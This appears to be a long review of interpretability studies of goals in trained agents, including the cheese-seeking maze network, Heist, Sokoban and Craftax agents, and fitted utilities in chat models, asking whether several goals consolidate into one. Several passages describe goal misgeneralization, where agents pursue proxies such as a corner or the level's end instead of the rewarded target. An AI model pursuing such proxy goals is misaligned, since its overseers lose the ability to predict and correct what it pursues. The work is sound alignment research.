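A second measurement gave weaker support. The team measured how much swapping channels changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the average change was 1.26 percent with the cheese in a random place and 0.88 percent with it in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, it was 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Only the cheese channels were clearly sensitive to where the cheese was, but about 70 percent of the effect of swapping them remained when the cheese had not moved. Turner would have expected a stronger result if the hypothesis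 were true. The channels the team picked may affect behavior strongly for all sorts of reasons. The average also gives a trivial change in a dead end the same weight as a reversal at the fork, so the 200-maze test is probably the better guide.

### Redirecting the mouse with one number

If the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, putting false values in them should send the mouse somewhere else. To redirect the mouse, the researchers choose a target square and find the matching point in channel 55's grid. They run the network on the unaltered picture as far as the middle layer, overwrite the activation at that point with +5.5, and let the later layers compute the action probabilities. They repeat this at every step. Real cheese usually produces values of about 0.6 in this channel, so the false signal is about nine times as strong. The researchers chose 5.5 by trying different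 values on one maze.

Changing this one activation out of 32,768 often makes the mouse walk to the target area and ignore the real cheese. The edit works best when the target is toward the top right. For the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that editing 11 activations would succeed about 50 percent of the time for targets in the top left and 14 percent for targets in the bottom right.

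To measure the effect more carefully, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path of *t* steps to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse takes each step:

path probability = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

This makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. The relative difference grows with path length because the probabilities multiply. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3 percent of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6 percent. These are not success rates, because the mouse can also arrive after a few wrong moves.

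Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that parts of the network they had not found also track the cheese. Real cheese affects all of these parts, while an edit affects only the channels the researchers chose. Their inference is probably right, but some of the gap may arise because the edit is crude. It puts an unnaturally large value into a grid coarser than the maze.

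Counting goal circuits by eye during training could therefore mislead researchers. They might find 11 cheese channels at one checkpoint and six at the next only because the other five had become harder to recognize.

The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Whatever draws the mouse toward the top right apparently kept working while the researchers manipulated the cheese signal, as one would expect if seeking the cheese and seeking the corner depend on partly separate circuits.

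### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also built steering vectors by subtracting the activations from one run of the network from those of another. For the cheese vector, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

When the mouse is at the start, subtracting this vector gives the later layers exactly what they would have received with no cheese in the maze. But the team also subtracted the same vector at every other square, where the activations are different and the subtraction isn't guaranteed to work. In 100 mazes, this reduced the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so disruption alone doesn't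 explain the effect.

Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. The team had first guessed that the vector represented a general desire for cheese, but in that case adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removes the network's information about cheese at one place in the image, while adding it only repeats information the network already has. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in roughly the same place. The results fit this prediction, and the vector usually worked as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, although the results differed in a few mazes.

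Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, built the second vector after Grietzer noticed that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when it can get closer to the corner. Turner opened a path to the corner and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this top-right vector made a mouse that used to stop short of the corner go all the way. Adding half the vector had a small effect, and adding 20 times the vector ruined the mouse's behavior. A vector from one maze often worked in others, wherever the cheese was, but a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

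When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn more strongly to the corner. The two effects roughly added up, and the team was surprised that they did not interfere with each other. This is the study's best evidence of separately editable goal circuits, one of the four candidate signs to track during training.

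The evidence would be stronger if the vectors clearly acted on goals. Each works in only one direction, whereas a control for a goal's strength should be able to both raise and lower it. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that the top-right vector raises it. But the vector comes from a change in the walls, so adding it might instead make the network respond as if there were an open path to the corner. In that case, the researchers would have altered two perceptions separately and learned less about the goals that use them.

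### Where the cheese is, or the wish to reach it

A commenter on the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. If the cheese moves, the mouse's model of the maze should change, but its desire for cheese need not.

Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as part of changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse toward a location that tracks the cheese if there is any. He added that any motivation must break down into simple operations that do not look like motivation, so it's natural to wonder where the motivation is when looking at one piece. Grietzer answered more specifically that different channels encoding the cheese's position seem to start different computations,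 each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, edits to channels 55 and 88 had similar effects, but an edit to channel 42 mattered only in certain parts of the maze.

The commenter agreed that motivation reduces to simpler things but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, because such an agent might respond to the same false belief in many ways, depending on its plans. The commenter would use the word "values" only for the parts of an agent, if any exist, that allow control even when the agent is this capable. Turner accepted that redirecting an advanced AI system in this way would be impractical, but he was more interested in learning how training produces motivational circuits.

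The commenter seems to be right about the channels themselves. In a convolutional network, information spreads only a short distance at each layer. By the middle layer, cheese in the center of the picture can affect a patch of about 10 × 10 activations in each channel's 16 × 16 grid, and cheese in a corner only 5 × 5. So if the mouse is far from the cheese, the activation at the cheese's position can't depend on where the mouse is. The choice between cheese and corner depends on the mouse's position, so the network must make it later. Channel 55 also appears to mark the cheese whether or not the mouse is going to pursue it. These channels encode something the network might pursue, which doesn't make them a goal representation, because that has to encode what the network is pursuing. Grietzer's answer may still be correct about the circuits that read them.

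Another commenter proposed a way to find the layer where the network moves from interpreting the picture to planning. Subtracting the cheese vector from the picture's pixels would erase the cheese. Subtraction should have the same effect at later layers as long as the network is still interpreting the picture, so planning would begin at the first layer where it fails. Turner tried the subtraction at every available layer, but only to choose one to study.

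### Closer to the output

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) searched the last convolutional layer for what determines the mouse's direction. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. High total activation in this channel goes with moving up, and channel 73 has a similar link to moving right. In mazes like those used in training, the cheese was almost always up when channel 121 had a high total. When the cheese was placed elsewhere in testing, the mouse still went up in 95 percent of mazes with a high total, but this usually did not lead it to the cheese. Modifying channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 percent.

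The author hypothesizes that many components each push toward a particular move, some in response to cheese and some in response to the corner, and that the last layers add up the pushes. A commenter pointed out that this is essentially shard theory's account of a decision.

At this layer, the two goals share components. Channel 121 pushes the mouse up whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, so editing it could disrupt both pursuits. This overlap would be a poor sign of consolidation, because any network limited to four moves must eventually turn all its goals into those moves. Researchers who count separately editable circuits would likely find fewer near the output, even in a network with many goals. They would need to compare the same layer at each checkpoint, preferably a layer that comes before the network turns its goals into moves.

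The network's own estimate of value can differ from the goal it pursues. The training method produces two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the two in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall. A probe trained on the critic's estimates would therefore have misidentified what the agent was pursuing.

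### What consolidation would look like in the mouse

In the weak form of consolidation, the mouse would weigh cheese against the corner by a fixed rule, such as the discounting formula above. The cheese's distance from the corner would then no longer affect how strongly the cheese attracted the mouse. Alternatively, the corner might lose its pull, leaving cheese as the only goal. Adding the top-right vector would then do nothing, and false cheese signals would attract the mouse as well at the bottom left as at the top right. A broader goal could also replace both, such as reaching whatever ends the episode. Suppressing the network's representation of that goal should then stop the mouse from seeking either the cheese or the corner.

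The closest thing to a test is a comparison of the 15 networks. Networks trained with larger cheese regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but Langosco and colleagues found that the networks still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The 1 × 1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, and the 2 × 2 network rarely does. For the other 13, Mini and colleagues fitted the same three-distance regression, using about 550 mazes each. The coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner was always negative, ranging from −1.21 to −2.29, with no clear trend toward zero as the region grew. It was −1.28 for the 5 × 5 network and −1.73 for the 15 × 15 network.

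This coefficient should have shrunk if wider training had produced a network that sought only cheese. Instead, cheese seems to have become more attractive overall, while its distance from the corner still mattered. The comparison is rough. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of such coefficients are unreliable, and a network that nearly always finds the cheese provides few failures from which to estimate them.

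Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks. He had predicted, with 80 percent confidence, that it would visibly work on at least seven of the 14. It worked on every network that sought cheese, although the 2 × 2 case was somewhat ambiguous. In one maze, adding the vector made the 6 × 6 network seek cheese more, which it had not done for the 5 × 5 network. Subtracting it made the 14 × 14 network weakly avoid the cheese instead of ignoring it. These results suggest that the method does not depend on a peculiarity of one network, but they do not show whether the cheese and corner circuits are more closely connected in networks with wider training. Nobody reported a search for cheese channels in the other networks or repeated the swapping and retargeting measurements on them. Turner also did not report testing the top-right vector on them, which would have been the most direct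 way to see whether the pull toward the corner was weakening inside the networks.

Even with those measurements, the 15 networks would not replace checkpoints. Langosco and colleagues trained each network separately, so the goals in the 6 × 6 network did not develop from those in the 5 × 5 one. The networks also differ in the mazes they saw rather than in capability, while the people who expect consolidation mostly link it to growing capability.

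Mini and colleagues did not track the network's internals during training. The follow-up on channel 121 offers a self-described wild guess that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then shifted toward the cheese, and that training stopped once it succeeded every time, before the old goal had gone. If so, checkpoints would show a corner goal first, a cheese goal later, and perhaps the corner goal fading if training continued. Other work shows that internal changes can continue after behavior has settled. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) followed a network learning to take the shortest path across a grid and estimated the effective complexity of its solution throughout training. In every run, the estimate gradually fell after the agent had learned to move straight to its target, though its behavior hardly changed. The estimate does not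 distinguish one goal from another, so it can't show whether goals are merging. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, internal plans emerged at the same time as planning-like behavior, so they would give no advance warning of that behavior.

The maze network would suit the missing experiment well. Researchers could continue training the 5 × 5 network while occasionally putting the cheese outside its usual region. A little variety might be enough to change its behavior, since placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun training levels made agents go for it much more often. At each checkpoint, the researchers could measure how strongly the top-right vector attracts the mouse, how well false cheese signals work far from the corner, and which way the mouse goes at a fixed set of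 forks, to see which of these changes first.

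## Later game-playing agents with several goals

The maze-solving network had channels that tracked the cheese, so a network with several targets might have a separate set of channels for each. In a follow-up, researchers trained a smaller network of the same kind on Heist, a related maze game with up to three locked doors and a gem behind them. The agent has to collect the keys in a fixed order, first blue, then green, then red. The researchers hoped to learn how an agent chooses between targets.

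That part of the plan failed. When the researchers removed the locks so that the agent could walk straight to any object, it went for the blue key first about 93 percent of the time, rather than picking the most efficient target. Since the agent was mostly following a fixed order, there was little decision-making to study, so the researchers looked instead at how the network keeps track of its current target.

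Researchers ran the agent through a T-shaped maze and recorded its activations at every step for four versions of the maze image, which differed only in the object at the end of the arm. A few channels in the first layer specialized in one object. In later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different overall levels. The activations for different objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers measured. Sparse autoencoders, which might have separated the objects into distinct features, showed the same shared pattern.

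Adding one constant to every activation in a late layer changed which object the agent went for. With +4.8 it went for the green key 94 percent of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52 percent of the time. Steering vectors like the cheese vector worked much less well. Adding a positive constant seems to work because negative activations mark the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to do. As the agent collects each object, the activations around that spot rise toward zero, so adding the constant makes the layer look as it does later in the game, when the blue key is gone. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant sends the agent to the red key, and the researchers could not predict which constant would lead to which object.

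A better test used values that the network produces in normal play. The researchers put four objects in the four arms of a cross and set the channels' activations for three arms to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. The channels therefore mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects. A probe identified the current target with 99 percent accuracy, but the order is fixed, so the current target is always the first key in that order still in the picture.

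In training, the keys were steps on the way to the gem, so the four targets did not compete, and a network that handles them in sequence can use the same channels for all of them from the start. Someone counting separately editable goal circuits would probably have found one circuit for all four targets here, and might have mistaken that for consolidation.

### Agents trained on one goal and then another

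In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young gave agents goals that could conflict. Each goal was an object with a color and a shape, such as a red cross. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, using a different red or black object for each copy. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. Each maze contained only one object, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross never learned what to do when it saw both.

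The two-object tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a color or shape that was new to these agents. Brown and Young summarized the choices with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Each object gets a separate score for each agent, and the difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent prefers one to the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. This figure leaves out near-ties and includes another 190 agents, many of which trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

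The training of the 108 agents did not require their preferences to be this orderly. But adding up separate, fixed attractions to colors and shapes would produce equally orderly preferences, and the agents' preferences did follow colors and shapes. Shape usually mattered more than color. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. An agent trained on a red diamond was an exception and preferred red things to diamonds.

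Three patterns appeared in the agents with two stages of training:

- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross was still strongly attracted to blue things and to diamonds.
- Features that appeared in both goals became stronger. After a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than if only its second goal had been red.
- Established values inhibited new ones. The same agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

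Together, the last two patterns make the order of training matter. When two goals share a feature, the agent tends to value the unshared feature of the goal it was trained on first more than the unshared feature of the second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no features in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's model, called latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, which together determine how much each color and shape is worth. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. The model simulates training one stage at a time, adjusting the ten variables in whatever direction would earn a simple agent more reward.

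If a stage has no distractors and runs until the values settle, the model's solution implies that training on a goal *g* changes the value *V* of any object *x* by

Δ*V*(*x*) = (*V*ₘₐₓ − *V*(*g*)) · *s*(*x*, *g*) / *s*(*g*, *g*).

Here *V*ₘₐₓ is the value at which the agent pursues its goal well enough that training stops changing the value, *V*(*g*) is the goal's value at the start of the stage, and *s* measures how similarly the network represents two objects. The first factor is the gap left for training to close. The fraction spreads the change over everything that resembles the goal.

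A simplified case reproduces all three patterns. Suppose *V*ₘₐₓ is 1, all values start at zero, and similarity is the number of features two objects share. Training on a red diamond makes red and diamond worth 0.5 each. When training moves to the red cross, the agent already values it at 0.5 because it is red, which leaves a gap of 0.5 to *V*ₘₐₓ. Red and cross each gain 0.25.

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
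|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Old values persist in this example because nothing reduces them. New values stay small when an old value already produces part of the behavior the new goal requires. Psychologists who study animal conditioning call this second effect blocking. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone. Some of the learning curves fit this explanation. Agents usually did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some did not, because they were already attracted to a feature of the new goal.

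In the full model, Brown and Young fit the similarities to the agents' choices. The cross shape counts about twice as much as red and more than five times as much as black, which is also the color of the walls. The model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes are equally likely and 0.092 for the best possible model that gives each object one score. A version using only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 0.204, so the early goals matter. The order of the stages has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation, since a version without it scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model.

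The model also made fairly good predictions about agents trained in two stages when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. This is good evidence that it describes more than the data it was fitted to. However, they trained each agent only once, using one kind of network and one kind of maze.

### What nobody measured inside these agents

Brown and Young inferred the ten latent variables from each agent's training history, using numbers fitted to agents' choices. They did not look inside the network, which may contain something similar or may produce the same choices in a very different way.

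The model also could not detect consolidation, because it assigns each object one fixed value. It would do this even if blue and diamond were separate shards that controlled the agent's behavior at different times. It also could not distinguish an agent that still values diamonds for their own sake from one that pursues them only because of some broader goal.

In one result, agents trained on more colors and shapes pursued more kinds of object. They may have acquired more separate attractions, or they may have begun to learn something more general, such as going to anything that isn't a wall. The second would be a small case of value systematization, but we can't tell from a preference score which of the two happened.

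To find out, researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout the second stage and examine a layer close to the choice of action, such as the one whose 512 activations feed directly into the network's output. They could show the network mazes with one object each, fit a linear probe to that object's Elo score, and test the probe on combinations of color and shape left out of the fitting. That would show whether the network computes anything like these scores.

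The researchers would then need to edit the network. In an agent that had moved from a blue diamond to a red cross, they could suppress whatever represents blue and repeat the two-object tests. If the agent had a list of separate attractions, it should stop pursuing blue things but still pursue crosses. If it had one broader goal, suppressing blue should have little effect as long as the agent could still see the object, while suppressing the broader goal should disrupt every pursuit. Running both measurements at each checkpoint would also show whether the internal change came before the change in choices.

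### A language model distracted by a key

Arghal and colleagues examined the internals of an agent with a competing attraction, but not how it represented that attraction. The agent was a language model navigating a grid. They decoded the goal's location from its activations and also tried to decode its plans, by training a small network to predict its next ten moves. The network predicted all ten at once so that it could not build a route by continuing its own earlier guesses. It predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time from activations recorded just before the model acted, and 42 percent of the time from activations recorded before the model began to reason, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer routes. From these, the network got all of the first five moves right in 7 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent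 for guessing.

The model seems to represent a rough route before it reasons and mainly the next step afterward. Researchers comparing checkpoints would therefore need to measure them at the same point in the reasoning. Otherwise, the goal might appear to fade when only the timing of the measurement had changed.

The useless key that drew the agent off its path in earlier tests also attracted it when picking up the key required no detour. In a grid with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed the key, the agent collected the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in the same grid without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, the difference could be chance. Arghal and colleagues' results show that a model can represent a goal and a route while something else also attracts it. Because they fitted their probes on grids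 without keys, the results don't show how the network represents the other attraction or where the two interact.

### A network that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A group of researchers has spent several years working out how a network of about 1.3 million parameters plays it. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. An optimizer here is a system that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion, which may differ from the reward it was trained on.

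In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) first concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare plans and choose the best, because they found no representation of how good each plan was. The network still plainly had a plan and used it. Their probes predicted the direction of its pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy, and editing the activations to change a predicted push changed the actual push about half the time. The network had also learned to pace back and forth before its first push, which gave it more time to compute.

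A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found what looked like a comparison. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected the channels one at a time and found that many store the plan directly. If the channel for "right" is active at a square, a box on that square will be pushed right. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it.

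When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and deleted the connections that carry this suppression, and both routes stayed active. They also erased what the network had stored in the 59 channels that hold paths, which lowered its solve rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main components.

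Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an optimizer that training produced, and that the strength of a path works much like an estimate of its value. The match is loose, and in their slides they call path strength only "sort of a value function". In training, every step lowers the score by 0.1 points, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet a path's strength does not depend on its length. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because a shorter path connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

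The preference for short routes is thus real, but it comes from how fast the paths grow and is not encoded in any activation. A probe for the value of a short route might find nothing. A researcher who counted the network's goals by their representations would miss this preference, and could miss a more important one in the same way.

The group has explained in unusual detail how this network plans, but its goal is less certain. The plans start from boxes and targets, which fits the goal of putting boxes on targets, but that is also the only thing training rewarded. The researchers did not test the network in levels where a different goal would have led to different moves.

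### Goals stored in the weights

Another agent has many things to pursue, but no one has found a goal representation in it. *Craftax* is a survival game, similar to a two-dimensional *Minecraft*, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* trained a network with about 5 million weights to play it and fitted probes for the subgoals it might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the contents of the game screen, because the situation usually makes the next step obvious. Steering with the probes' directions did not change what the agent pursued.

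Editing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further with a reward for just one activity, such as killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the copy at that activity. The author suggests that the agent has separate reflexes for separate goals, rather like shards, and that the transplant strengthens one of them. This is plausible, but the transplanted weights came from copies trained for another 50 million steps, so they may have added a new goal instead of amplifying an existing one.

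*Searching for Goals*, a fuller account of the same work, also measures how many of the most-changed weights two activities share, and how well the agent performs one activity after receiving the weights for both. Repeating these measurements at successive checkpoints could help detect consolidation. If the agent's goals were merging, training it for one activity should increasingly alter the weights behind the others. The overlap would have to rise more than it does for skills that every activity needs, such as walking.

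### Did any of these agents move toward one goal?

There is no good evidence that any of these agents' goals consolidated into one, and few of the studies could have detected it. The Heist researchers saved 60 checkpoints over about 800 million training steps, but took most of their results from one. The pattern of negative activations persisted across checkpoints, while the roles of individual channels drifted, so a list of goal channels made at one checkpoint would need to be rechecked at the next. They did not report whether the network ever had separate channels for each key in its later layers.

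The Sokoban researchers did follow training, but they saw the network develop skill at a single task throughout. The benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels while it shrank on medium ones.

Brown and Young come closest to a direct comparison. They trained each of the 96 other agents from one of their 12 single-goal agents, so each pair shows the same network before and after its second stage. Agents mostly kept their first attraction and added a second, which is the opposite of consolidation. This counts only slightly against consolidation, because no maze in those two stages contained both goals, so an agent lost nothing by keeping them separate, and because these small networks can't reflect on their goals. Brown and Young also raise the possibility that far longer training would weaken early values, as it sometimes does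 with other shortcuts that networks learn first. That would resemble the delayed shift that Ngo calls grokking values, but they did not train any agent long enough to see it.

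## Fitted utilities and utility probes in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest published evidence that preferences become more unified as networks grow more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, they asked 23 chat models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices of more capable models fit a single utility function more closely, and in larger models a linear probe could predict the utilities from activations. The team concluded that value systems emerge with scale. However, they compared different finished models rather than following one through training, so the results don't show several goals turning into one.

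### From pairwise choices to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question presented two of them as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only a letter as the answer. The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order. If a model chose the kayak in 17 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 85 percent preference for it.

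The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and the team asked about 8,965 of them. It started with a random batch, then favored pairs whose estimated utilities were close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. It tested the fitted utilities on held-out random pairs.

A Thurstonian model turns the choices into utilities. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins, so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

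*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. An algorithm adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. The means are the fitted utilities.

Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a coffee mug has a mean utility of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 1, and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the probability would be Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

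Models sometimes choose an option for its position rather than its content. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked option A in either order. But it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and across many models it improved the fitted utilities' predictions of held-out choices. This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't prove that the model is expressing indifference, because averaging would also help if the habit were a meaningless bias that only shows when two options are close.

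### Coherence rises with capability

The team used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, as its measure of scale. It then compared the models on completeness, transitivity and fit. It measured completeness (having a preference or being indifferent between any two outcomes) by average confidence, or how lopsided a model's 20 answers were. It measured transitivity by how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, and fit by how often the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in a held-out pair.

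| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Probability of a cycle | −0.79 (using its logarithm) | about 2.5% | about 33% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.76 | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Random answers score above 50 percent on confidence because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. The paper puts the probability of a cycle below 1 percent for the largest models, although its figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5 percent. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reported a somewhat weaker correlation for confidence (0.80) and measured fit differently, but found the same trends.

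GPT-4o's choices are clearly far from random, but some of the rise in coherence with MMLU score may come from better comprehension. Anyone who understands the options will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, and many randomly chosen pairs are probably about this easy. A weak model may misread the options or have trouble with the answer format, which would make its choices look incoherent whatever its goals. MMLU partly measures the same skills, since it also requires models to read several options and answer with a letter.

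*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the method to educational values and likewise uses fit to measure how coherent preferences are. But even a perfect fit would not show how many goals a model has, because a fixed weighted sum of many goals also produces coherent preferences.

One of two further tests of the utilities' structure used lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility should value a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap between the lottery's utility and this average shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. Passing this test requires more than a consistent ranking, but an agent whose utility is a weighted sum of several goals would also pass, provided that it averaged over the prizes in the same way for each goal.

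The other test measured whether models value things as means to an end, using 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70 percent chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20 percent chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out and leaves. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard should be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. More capable models' utilities fit this pattern better, with a correlation of −0.56 between the size of the error in the fit and MMLU scores. The errors were much larger when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely.

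An agent with a hundred separate goals would also value hard work for what it leads to, so this doesn't establish the strong form of consolidation, in which old values survive only as means to a broader one. To find the strong form, researchers would have to show that a model has one final goal and values everything else, including honesty, only for its consequences.

### Different finished models

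The models came from several developers and included small open models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. They differed in size, training data and the final training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even within one family, a larger model is not a later stage of a smaller one. The correlations therefore describe how finished models differ. They can't show whether any model went from several goals to one, or how long before such a change a warning sign would appear.

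Researchers could run the same procedure on checkpoints. The paper's models include two from OLMo, whose developers publish many intermediate checkpoints. Early checkpoints can't reliably answer a forced-choice question, however, so their preferences would look incoherent at first in any case. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which studies the transfer of beliefs between checkpoints, uses a simpler Thurstonian model that gives every outcome the same variance. It refits the utilities to 1,000 random resamples of the data to estimate how much a score might vary by chance. A study of consolidation would need a similar estimate because differences between neighboring checkpoints may be small.

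### What the probes found

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models by recording a model's activations as it read one outcome at a time. They trained linear probes to turn these activations into a mean and a variance for each outcome, then used the Thurstonian formula to predict the model's choices.

The researchers compared the probe's accuracy at the best layer of three Llama models, which have 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance in the smallest model and rose with size, approaching the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to choices. The paper plots these accuracies but does not give the numbers. In a separate comparison of four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the probe's error was lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

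The probe works on each outcome by itself, before the model has anything to compare it with. Its success therefore suggests that larger models compute information about single outcomes that could serve as ratings, which the consistency of their choices would not show by itself.

The rise in probe accuracy, however, may partly repeat the behavioral result. If a small model's choices are nearly random, no probe can predict them, however clearly the model represents what is good or bad. The researchers could have tested this by training a probe on the small model's activations to predict the large model's utilities. If the probe succeeded, the small model would already contain the information, and scale would mainly have improved how models use it.

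The paper also does not show that the models use the information the probes detect. Steering along the probe's direction would test this directly, but the researchers did not report doing so and left editing the model's representations to future work. Gilg and colleagues, who later built on this method to study personas, did test whether steering changed choices.

The team retrained Llama-3.1-8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which was the closest they came to an intervention. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But this training adjusted the model's weights to produce particular answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the direction the probe found has any effect.

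### Two meanings of convergence

The paper also reports "utility convergence", meaning that different models come to have similar utilities. This differs from consolidation, which concerns the goals within one model. Either could happen without the other, since two models might share the same long list of separate values, or each might develop a single goal that the other lacks.

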